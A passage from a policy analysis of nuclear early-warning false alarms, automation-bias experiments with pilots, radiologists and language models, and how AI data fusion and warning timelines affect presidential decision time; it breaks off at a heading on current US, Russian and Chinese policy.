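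Activating the system connected Yeltsin with his commanders but didn't order anything, so Pry's description seems too strong. But if Yeltsin's statement is true, the alarm reached a head of state who had to consider it within minutes. No American alarm up to June 1980 had led to the conference that would include the president.

### Which checks worked, and what AI would do to them

The table sets out six checks and whether each helped people to reject the alarm.

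| Check | Moon, 1960 | Test data, 1979 | Chip, 1980 | Petrov, 1983 | Rocket, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor | None available | Yes | Yes | Only later | Unclear |
| Raw or less processed data | Probably | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, the track |
| Implausible attack pattern | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political context | Unconfirmed | Possibly | No sign of it | Pointed to attack | Probably |
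| Distrust of a new system | Possibly | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes | No sign of it |
| Authority to wait | Yes | Yes | Yes | In practice | Yes |

Separate sensors mattered most in 1979 and 1980, when the fault lay in NORAD's computers, not the sensors. They helped because all four main command posts had direct lines to the satellites and the coastal radar. But the northern radars that watched for land-based missiles reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and passed on the results. AI fusion would keep this check if the direct lines stayed and staff still looked at them. Replacing the lines with the fused picture would remove it, and a budget office might well propose doing so, since on a normal day the lines only repeat what the main display shows.

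Access to less processed data is a separate safeguard because it can expose a mistake even when there is only one sensor. In 1960 the important clue was the absence of any predicted impact point. A model built to deliver a complete assessment might fill in its best estimate, hiding that clue. Designers could avoid this by having the software leave the field blank and flag the omission. This could also strengthen the check by pointing out missing data that a hurried officer might overlook.

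Differences between displays also helped staff doubt the warning in June 1980. If every command post had shown the same 200 missiles, staff would have lost one of their three reasons for doubt. Brown's temporary remedy was to switch to a backup computer that gave all the command posts the same information. This was a reasonable way to avoid the faulty equipment, but it meant a fault in the backup might look the same everywhere. AI fusion is usually meant to produce one common picture, so it would tend to remove this check even when it makes the picture more accurate.

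Whether an attack pattern seems implausible depends on what people think an attack would look like. Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a real attack. In 1995 a single rocket was enough to cause alarm, because it fitted a theory about how a war might begin. The 1979 simulation looked completely plausible. Software could strengthen the check against crude faults, for example by flagging missiles reported to have landed on a city where people were still answering the telephone. It would help less against realistic false data. A model trained on simulated attacks might be especially likely to classify the 1979 data as a real attack, because that data was itself a simulated attack.

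The evidence on political context is mixed. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks fairly low tension encouraged scepticism in 1979, though the National Security Archive describes US-Soviet relations as already worsening. In 1983 the political context made the false alarm more believable. If an AI model's warning already takes into account intelligence about a rival's intentions, officers can't use that intelligence as a separate reason to doubt the warning. In 1995, AI might have helped by matching the radar track to Norway's launch notice. A shared list of announced launches would also have helped, provided someone kept it up to date and the radar crews could see it.

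Distrust of a new system is the hardest check to preserve. Thule's radar had been in service for four days, and the Soviet satellites were also new. People stop doubting equipment that works well, so an AI filter that was right month after month would weaken this check. Engineers would also update the model from time to time, and each update would make it unproven again, although the screen looked the same. Staff would have no reason to renew their doubts unless someone told them about the change.

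*Authority to wait* doesn't depend directly on software. NORAD's commander could report no confidence in an alarm, and Petrov in effect took the same authority by calling the warning false before he knew whether it was. Waiting was still uncomfortable. On 3 October 1979, a radar falsely reported a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon, and the Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". AI could support an officer who waits by showing what evidence should arrive next and when, such as the time a radar should detect the missile. It could also make waiting harder to defend, if the log recorded that an officer had waited while the system reported 99%.

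### Only the cases that ended well

All these alarms ended without a nuclear launch, so we can't tell from them how often the checks would fail. None of the four serious American alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to disaster, but with so few cases, the chance of disaster per alarm could still have been as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. This calculation also assumes that a disaster would have been recorded, though a nuclear war might have left no archives or historians.

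The list of known cases is also incomplete. The public didn't learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. The Archive cites Blair for the claim that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. Far less is public about the Soviet Union, and almost nothing about China. Governments may be more willing to release files on alarms that their staff handled well.

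This objection rules out any claim that people catch false alarms reliably, but it is weaker against conclusions about how particular checks work. The documents show why satellite data exposed the chip's false warning in June 1980, and that explanation would hold even if a worse alarm were still secret. The record also includes checks that failed, and their failure doesn't depend on the witnesses having survived. The new software missed the repeat on 6 June, the Atlantic command confirmed missiles that did not exist, and Norway's notice didn't reach the people who needed it. In each case another check still worked, but a designer can't assume that one will next time, particularly if a single AI system performs several of the checks.

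Luck helped too. The Archive reports Sagan's argument that the American alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. In mid-March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, staff checking the sensors for reassurance would have found real missiles in flight.

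### Procedure and judgment

Most of the American record suggests that safety depends less on having the right person on duty than Petrov's story implies. In 1979 and 1980, several command posts compared a processed report with sensor data, as their procedures and equipment were set up for them to do. A competent officer at any of them would probably have reached the same answer. The "human safeguards" that Brown trusted worked largely because engineers had given people a second way to get the data. Requiring a person in the same job, without that second way to get the data, would not reproduce the safeguard.

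Following procedure also created some of the danger. Crews started the bombers' engines and the Pacific airborne command post took off, moves that rivals can observe. After the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond, setting off a chain reaction. A US defence official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen. If both sides used AI fusion, one country's precautions against a false alarm could enter the other country's model as accurate data, with nothing to show that a broken chip had caused them.

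Judgment and procedure are therefore hard to separate. Hart and Goldwater wanted checklists for the pressure of a real attack, but doubted that any checklist could cover every case. No checklist included the moon, a test attack on the live screens or a stream of random twos. Procedure got the evidence to people quickly, but someone still had to decide that it didn't fit a real attack. Petrov had the least help from procedure. His satellite display gave the warning its highest rating and the radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, so he had to rely on his own idea of what an attack would look like and his knowledge of the system's faults.

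## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Petrov and the American watch staff rejected their computers' warnings, but a handful of alarms is too few to show how often other people would. Psychologists have tried to measure this by giving people a computer aid that is usually right, deliberately making it wrong a few times, and counting how many of the mistakes people catch. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, when other available evidence suggests the machine is wrong.

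Relying too much on a machine leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong prompt, such as when an officer confirms a false missile track even though the radar shows nothing. An *omission error* is missing something the machine didn't flag, such as a real track that the software marked as harmless. To measure either one, experimenters have to give people a second source that shows the right answer. Otherwise, a mistake might only mean that people had no way to check.

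### Students and pilots in simulated flight

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the design. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

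Students without the aid missed an average of 3% of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 41%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average they guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right about 94% of the time, so they didn't have especially high trust in it.

Even so, the aid improved the overall score from 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the aid worked and might miss the new errors. The students were a poor check on the aid. They responded correctly to 94% of its accurate announcements but also followed 65% of the false ones, so they were only about 1.4 times as likely to follow the aid when it was right as when it was wrong.

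Students may not try very hard at an unfamiliar game, so results from professional pilots are more informative. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. An inspector who relied on interviews would therefore have wrongly expected these pilots to leave the engine running.

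Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found in *Automation Bias* that when pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. After a false alarm, an officer might likewise sincerely report that a second sensor had agreed, so investigators would need a recording of what each screen displayed.

### Doctors with wrong readings

Radiologists, like missile-warning staff, are trained to find rare and serious things in ambiguous images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

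In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in blood vessels on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Some of the AI's flags were false. Experience protected people to different degrees in the two experiments.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion, then wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI, then false AI flag |
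|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80%, then 20% | 63%, then 23% |
| Moderate | 81%, then 25% | 60%, then 47% |
| Very experienced | 82%, then 46% | 63%, then 63% |

Neither result settles the matter. Each figure for the brain scans comes from only 30 ratings. The mammogram study compared wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with unaided reading, so the right suggestions may have caused part of the gap by helping readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, cautions that the radiologists were responding to a simulated product, not one that hospitals use. Both studies suggest that experienced readers resist wrong advice better than beginners. But in the larger study, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

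Radiologists make omission errors too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a study that tracked readers' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Readers had the image in front of them but spent less time looking at it, apparently because nothing had prompted them to examine it closely. Warning staff need access to raw sensor data, but access does not ensure that they will study it when the software reports nothing.

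### Wrong answers from language models

Older aids gave a short prompt or a category, while a language model's output includes reasons, sources and replies to objections. These might help people spot the model's mistakes, or might make them more convincing.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries on questions about skin disease. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physicians kept their answer in 31 of these. Chanda and colleagues reasonably conclude that the physicians did not defer blindly to the model.

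When physicians thought that no source supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Trusting a supportive source was reasonable on average, since the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found support and on 66% of the others, but it misled physicians when a source seemed to support something false. The case counts are small, and the researchers didn't assign good or bad sources at random. Some physicians may have first decided that the model was right and then read the source generously.

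An intelligence summary with footnotes could mislead analysts in the same way. A footnote citing a real report that seems to support a false claim might do more harm than no footnote.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often participants followed it in the fifth.

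When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21% of the time. When they never saw the correct answers, they followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48%, and the researchers found no real difference in how persuasive the two were. Participants started out trusting and became sceptical only when they saw proof of mistakes. They also followed language models more often than human advisers (83% against 65%).

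Missile-warning staff get proof of whether the system was right about ordinary tracks, but not about assessments that an attack is under way. Intelligence analysts may wait months to learn whether a summary was right, or never find out.

In another experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people answered 67% of questions correctly when a language model was right and 25% when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, they were also slightly more confident, spent less time on the question (63 seconds instead of 71) and asked fewer follow-up questions. The researchers suggest that people's own intuitions may have pointed to the same wrong answers. If so, a false warning would be hardest to catch during a crisis, when it matches what staff already fear.

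### Cadets, and the effect of knowing about AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Most had no connection with the military. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

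People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know enough to feel at ease with AI but not enough to recognise its limits. A short introductory course could therefore make warning staff trust AI more without improving their judgment, but the study didn't test this, because it compared different people and didn't train anyone. It also counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measured how much people relied on AI rather than how often they made mistakes.

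In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

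This result is the most encouraging sign that military training helps, but it doesn't show that training was the cause. The cadets may have differed from the public before they arrived at West Point, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The advice was also wrong as often as it was right, so people lost nothing on average by ignoring it, and no military would field an aid that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so cadets who had worked for months with an excellent aid might have done worse.

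The cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when told that the aid had "undergone extensive testing", and 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The "tested" aid was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be if the label were true. Telling officers that a warning system has passed its tests will probably increase their trust in it, whether or not the tests were any good.

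### People who ignore good advice

People can also trust machines too little. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment even though the machine is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They found that people became less willing to rely on a statistical model after seeing it make forecasting mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

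The physicians in Chanda's study also kept a wrong answer in 36% of the cases where the model had given the right one. A watch officer who did the same might dismiss a correct report of an attack or a correct finding that a sensor had failed.

Kahn and colleagues report a much higher figure, with cadets and the public both rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That probably overstates the problem. The study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials in the calculation is about what it would be if all the easier trials with AI advice were included. If they were, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching AI advice and kept the same answer would count as rejecting good advice.

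*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Combining the two tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to lower accuracy when the AI was better.

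If an AI model becomes better than officers at sorting missile tracks, adding a human reviewer might therefore make the average decision worse. Supporters of automation could fairly use this to argue against requiring a person to review everything. But average accuracy counts all errors equally. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the software on a hundred harmless tracks but stops one false report of an attack would lower average accuracy and still be well worth having. Pooled averages don't show whether reviewers would stop that one report.

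### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People tend to stop searching sooner after seeing many pictures without a tool.

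Real missile events are rarer still in the Space Force's data, at about one for every 1,200 false ones. If the effect carries over, staff who had to judge every track by eye would miss some of the real ones, which is a good argument for using software to sort them. But once the software is in place, the reviewer's job is to find its mistakes. Improving the software can then weaken the human check on it, because the rarer its mistakes are, the more likely the reviewer is to miss one.

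*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were real. If a quarter were real, they answered roughly a quarter of all alarms. This is a poor strategy when people can't tell which quarter is real, because they will ignore most of the real alarms.

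Professionals who have information besides the alert may do better than laboratory participants. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 real-world warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, 45% of which were false. It found little evidence that controllers in centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded late. The controllers could see the aircraft on their own displays and had often acted before the alert sounded. Missile-warning staff who can see the underlying tracks are in a similar position, but those who see only the alert are more like the laboratory participants.

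### Which remedies worked

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that training people or telling them to be careful can't prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. They explain the bias largely through attention. People with several things to do pay less attention to the task that the machine usually handles well. Telling them to check everything doesn't give them more attention, and because the machine is usually right, they rarely face consequences for not checking.

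One of Skitka's later experiments qualifies that verdict. In it, 144 students did the same flight task, and the aid gave six wrong instructions. Students told that they *could* check the aid followed 3.8 of the six on average. Those told that they *must* check it followed 3.3, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group, told about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.6. This briefing reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and these students still followed more than four in ten of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every message made no difference to either kind of error.

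In the same experiment, some students worked in pairs, but adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. Skitka suggests one possible reason is *social loafing*, in which people make less effort when they share a task. But both students watched the same screen, and the second also had multiplication problems to solve. The result is therefore good evidence against adding another busy person at the same display, but weaker evidence against adding a reviewer who works separately from different data, as officers at the other command posts did in 1979 and 1980.

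When Mosier's team told pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who *felt* accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so the study doesn't show that an organisation can produce this attitude, and a signature on a form is even less likely to produce it.

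A popular proposal is to make people judge before they see the machine's answer. Kahn's cadets, Chanda's physicians and Jones's participants all did this, but some in each study still switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so judging first is not a complete defence. These studies can't show how much it helps, because they had no comparison group that saw the advice first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it more directly, along with other designs that slow people down, such as making them wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, which suggests that busy staff would look for ways around them.

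Showing people the machine's uncertainty has helped only modestly. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people relied more on a model when it displayed a high confidence score and less when it displayed a low one, but their final decisions were no more accurate. A low score gives a person reason to doubt the machine's answer, but someone with no other knowledge has nothing to replace it with. For warning staff, a score would be more useful alongside data that the model had not used.

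Explanations can backfire, as the physicians' experience with sources suggests. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs make people verify an output for themselves. A drafter who asks only for "explainable" AI could get a system that is more persuasive but doesn't help officers check its output.

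Jones and colleagues tested feedback, which had the clearest effect in the recent experiments. Commanders could give warning staff feedback on routine tracks and on false reports that trainers insert. These errors would have to be realistic, or staff would learn to spot only artificial ones.

### How much carries over to a nuclear alert

No published experiment reproduces a nuclear alert. The finding most likely to apply to one is that people overlook what a machine doesn't flag. Students, pilots and radiologists all face the same limit on attention, and warning staff would have more to attend to during an alert. The experiments may understate the danger, because participants always had the evidence the machine missed on their screens, whereas warning staff couldn't see a track that a filter had deleted.

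The high rates of obeying false prompts may not carry over to a lone missile alarm. Skitka's students had an aid that was right 94% of the time, so following it without checking usually worked. Missile-warning staff know from daily experience that nearly every alarm is false, and they habitually doubt them. The laboratory results fit better where the AI is usually right, for instance when it marks a track as harmless or names the type of missile. They would also fit if an AI filtered out so many false alarms that staff came to trust the ones it passed on.

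Higher stakes could make people more or less likely to catch a machine's mistakes. Mistakes in a laboratory have no serious consequences, so an officer who might be starting a nuclear war would presumably check harder than a student earning course credit. But the officer might also fear dismissing a real attack, and experimenters can't create that fear. The pilots in the simulator at least show that professional training and a familiar task aren't enough to make people check.

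The experiments are least informative about the leader. In nearly all of them, participants had a second source or knew enough about the subject to catch the error. A president on a conference call has neither advantage and depends on what the staff pass on. The closest comparison is probably the participants who argued with a language model, never saw the correct answers, and couldn't tell a reliable adviser from one that had been wrong every time.

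## How many minutes are left for judgment

A missile takes roughly thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the continental United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and a president on that conference call has only a small part of that time to decide. The staff use the first part to detect the launch, assess it and reach the president. A president who wants to fire the land-based missiles before an attack destroys them also has to give the order well before the warheads land, because the missile crews need time to launch.

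### The time budget

Blair's unofficial timeline gives a duration for each of these steps. The table adds them up for a Russian missile, then applies the same steps to a missile that arrives in fifteen minutes. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for a submarine-launched or hypersonic one, so fifteen minutes is a high estimate for the short case.

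| Step | Long warning (minutes) | Short warning (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of the attacking missile | 27 to 30 | 15 |
| Detecting the launch | 1 | 1 |
| First assessment by the warning teams | 3 | 3 |
| Reaching the president and assembling the conference | Up to 5 | Up to 5 |
| Briefing | 1 | 1 |
| Giving, verifying and sending the order | 3 | 3 |
| Crews checking the order and preparing to launch | 2 | 2 |
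| Missiles leaving their silos | 5 | 5 |
| **Left for the decision** | **7 to 10** | **None** |

Blair allows seven minutes. If the warheads took the full thirty minutes to arrive, the figure would be ten minutes, which matches his estimate of "at most 10 minutes" in The Japan Times (2017).

In the short case, the steps other than the decision take twenty minutes, five more than the missile's flight. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president's decision. Blair's schedule allows up to ten for this. Even if RAND's figure still held and the president picked up the telephone within a minute, only two minutes would remain for the decision.

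For the long case, the Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best, because establishing that an attack is under way takes up so much of the half-hour. That is at least four minutes less than Blair's estimate, a difference as large as the time his timeline gives to detection and first assessment together. Both estimates are unofficial reconstructions, so a drafter shouldn't write either into a requirement as a measured value.

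In Blair's timeline, ground radars detect the missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, so a president who insisted on radar confirmation would then have two to seven minutes left. The choice of response is also limited to prepared war plans or, "time permitting", an alternative requested from STRATCOM, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

Most nuclear decisions would probably allow more time than the deadline in the table. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) describe three situations in which a president might have to hurry. If an enemy had already used nuclear weapons in a regional war, the president might have hours or days to respond. If an enemy seemed about to use them, the president might have minutes or hours to strike first. Only a massive attack on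 American forces would impose the deadline in the table, and they consider that the least likely of the three.

That is reassuring only about real attacks. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 showed hundreds or thousands of missiles, the kind of attack that leaves the least time to decide. Leaders can therefore face the short deadline more often than such attacks actually happen.

### Weapons that shorten the budget

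Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast would probably escape detection throughout their flight. They couldn't cause a launch on warning by themselves, since there would be no warning. But a president who feared such an attack on Washington might order a strike early, while still alive to give the order. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership by cruise missiles or hypersonic gliders the most worrying threat to decision time.

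Hypersonic gliders fly very fast. American warning satellites and radars are poorly placed to detect and identify them, according to the same study. Because a glider can change course, its early track doesn't show where it will land, so part of its flight time is of little use for assessing the target.

The time left for judgment also depends on the direction of an attack. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit and could approach the United States from the south. Hays notes that the United States has shut down its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia. An infrared satellite might still detect a launch from that direction, but staff could have to wait longer for radar confirmation or decide without it.

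The Pentagon is adding many more satellites in several orbits to follow such weapons. Hays points out that these new networks lack the formal certification for nuclear use that the existing warning satellites have, and asks how much weight lower-quality data should get. Staff might therefore receive a longer track but need more time to decide whether to trust it.

An enemy could also attack the warning system. General John Hyten, then STRATCOM's commander, called the main infrared satellites "big, fat, juicy targets" in 2017. Chambers and colleagues expect the sensors to work at reduced capacity in a war, when Russia would also be most likely to attempt a disarming strike. Staff would then have to spend some of their few minutes working out whether missing data meant a fault, jamming or the start of an attack.

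A president who expects damage to communications to cut off contact with the nuclear forces has a reason to order a launch before that happens, and nobody can calculate when it will. Processing missile data faster doesn't relieve that pressure.

### Whether AI gives leaders time or takes it

Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, suggests in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI might detect an attack sooner and combine intelligence more quickly than people can. The president would then have longer to decide whether to strike, wait out the attack or do something else. People might take only a few minutes longer than the AI, he says, but "those few minutes matter a lot". Hays adds that clearer warning data could leave time for a longer conference with more participants.

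The time budget limits how much time AI could save. Detection takes about a minute in Blair's timeline, so instant detection would save about a minute at most, and the few seconds in DIU's display target hardly matter. Chambers and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about sensors, writing that "even a perfect detection capability would buy only additional seconds or minutes" because the missile's flight time sets the limit. They suggest that the United States could prioritize preventing false alarms instead.

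The few minutes Vaddi describes are possible only if AI also takes over the first assessment. If software did both steps instantly, the president would have eleven minutes instead of seven. But three of the four extra minutes would come from the warning teams, who use them to question the sensor sites and compare sources. The president can't make those checks, which exposed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

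AI could instead help the teams do more with the same three minutes, for example by immediately showing which sensors disagree. The president would gain no time but would get a better assessment. Based on the available figures, that seems the more valuable use.

Reaching the president and the advisers is the longest step before the decision. It can take five minutes, and data fusion doesn't shorten it. Chambers and colleagues recommend more reliable conference links and regular exercises for senior advisers, most of whom have had little exposure to the process. They also favour getting intelligence about an enemy's preparations earlier, which could give officials hours to prepare. AI might help with that. Chambers and colleagues consider the risk of misreading the signs manageable, because such intelligence would prompt planning, not a launch. But officials who expect an attack are more likely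 to believe a false alarm.

Their evidence is mostly expert opinion. They interviewed 33 specialists, held a workshop and ran two table-top exercises, but acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective. They don't report how many minutes any of their proposals saved.

Sceptics doubt that leaders would spend any saved time on judgment. If AI prepared response options faster, as General Cotton hoped, the president could use up the saved time comparing more of them. This might lead to a better choice of response, but it would leave no more time to ask whether the attack is real. Advisers could also use up the saved time explaining a new display.

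Faster intelligence can even create new deadlines. Chambers and colleagues give the example of North Korea preparing to move its missile launchers out of their bases. American leaders might see a brief opportunity to destroy the launchers before they leave and become harder to find. If AI located mobile launchers more often, leaders would face more of these opportunities. They would have little time to check the intelligence behind each one, and no missile would yet be in flight.

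Governments may also use better warning to plan a faster response. According to documents from the National Security Archive, the United States wrote launch on warning into its nuclear war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan, after infrared warning satellites had entered service. The sequence fits the sceptics' argument, but the satellites weren't the only cause. A 1968 history of the bomber and missile command had already suggested that launching on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles.

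Rivals might respond by speeding up too. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that states that feel at a disadvantage may accept more risk from AI in return for faster decisions. They also warn that processing could become too fast for people to supervise. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that American plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they launch give Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis. Those plans concern weapons, so the argument applies to AI only if AI makes such a strike seem more likely to succeed.

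Neither side has measured the effect of AI. The military could test the first claim by running the same exercise with and without an AI tool and recording when the president joined the call and when radar confirmation arrived. Observers would also need to record the minutes spent questioning the warning separately from those spent choosing a response. If a tool lengthened only the time for choosing a response, the president would have more time but no better chance of catching a false alarm. These exercises couldn't show how rivals would react, which would be revealed only by a change in their forces or procedures.

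### A deadline set by policy

The time for judgment ends when it would be too late to launch the missiles in silos. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017) explains that Cold War planners set this deadline so that those missiles could launch before an attack landed. A government willing to lose them could let the deadline pass. Its submarines at sea would probably survive, and they fire after the first warheads land anyway.

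Chambers and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can move if they get enough warning, but missiles in silos can't move. But an attack on a few silos would leave hundreds of other missiles, so the president would have little reason to hurry. The pressure to decide quickly would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed.

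The simplest alternative is to wait for the warheads to land and then retaliate with whatever forces remain. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this would give the president more time and make retaliation for a false alarm less likely, though any nuclear explosion on American soil would be catastrophic. But launching before the warheads land wouldn't prevent those explosions, because the attacking missiles would already be in flight. Waiting puts at risk the silo-based missiles and the president's ability to give an order afterwards.

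Waiting would reveal a false alarm, but staff would rely on the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Hays reports that work to modernise those sensors has lagged. A state that planned to wait would need the sensors, its communications and its chain of command to survive the attack.

*De-alerting* goes further by physically changing the missiles so that nobody can launch them for a set period. A panicked president could abandon a policy of waiting, but couldn't undo that change in seven minutes.

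The president could also choose a response before the warheads landed and have the surviving forces carry it out only after confirmed nuclear explosions. This would ease the fear that the president might die before giving an order. According to Blair, launch orders already include a launch time, so a delayed order might not need a new kind of message. The difficult part is handling a false alarm, because an order that took effect unless someone cancelled it could start a war if the cancellation didn't get through. An order that lapsed unless the explosions were confirmed would be safer.

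A state could also make its land-based missiles harder to destroy. The Obama administration considered putting U.S. missiles on mobile launchers to increase decision time, but chose to replace the existing silo-based missiles instead. Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping a mobile version possible, although it would be costly and politically unpopular.

Critics of these changes argue that the ability to launch quickly helps prevent an attack. An enemy sure it could destroy the silo-based missiles on the ground might be more willing to try. Retiring those missiles would leave the enemy only a few bases to hit, instead of hundreds of silos spread over several thousand square miles. Chambers and colleagues also point out that a president could make the opposite mistake from launching on a false alarm, and run out of time to order a strike that would have helped. They recommend keeping the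 option to launch quickly.

This reply is strongest against de-alerting. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review concluded that if the United States tried to return its missiles to alert during a crisis, an enemy would have a reason to attack before it finished. The reply is less persuasive against a policy of waiting, because the missiles would remain ready and an enemy couldn't be certain that the president would hold back. A public promise to wait would reduce that uncertainty. Keeping the policy secret would avoid this problem, but Chambers and colleagues warn that rivals might find out.

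The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Chambers and colleagues see very few circumstances in which a massive launch of silo-based missiles would be the logical response. They want an enemy to keep fearing that it might happen. The drawback is that the president and staff must still work to the seven-minute schedule whenever an alarm seems serious, even if the president would never choose to launch.

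### Current policy in the United States, Russia and China

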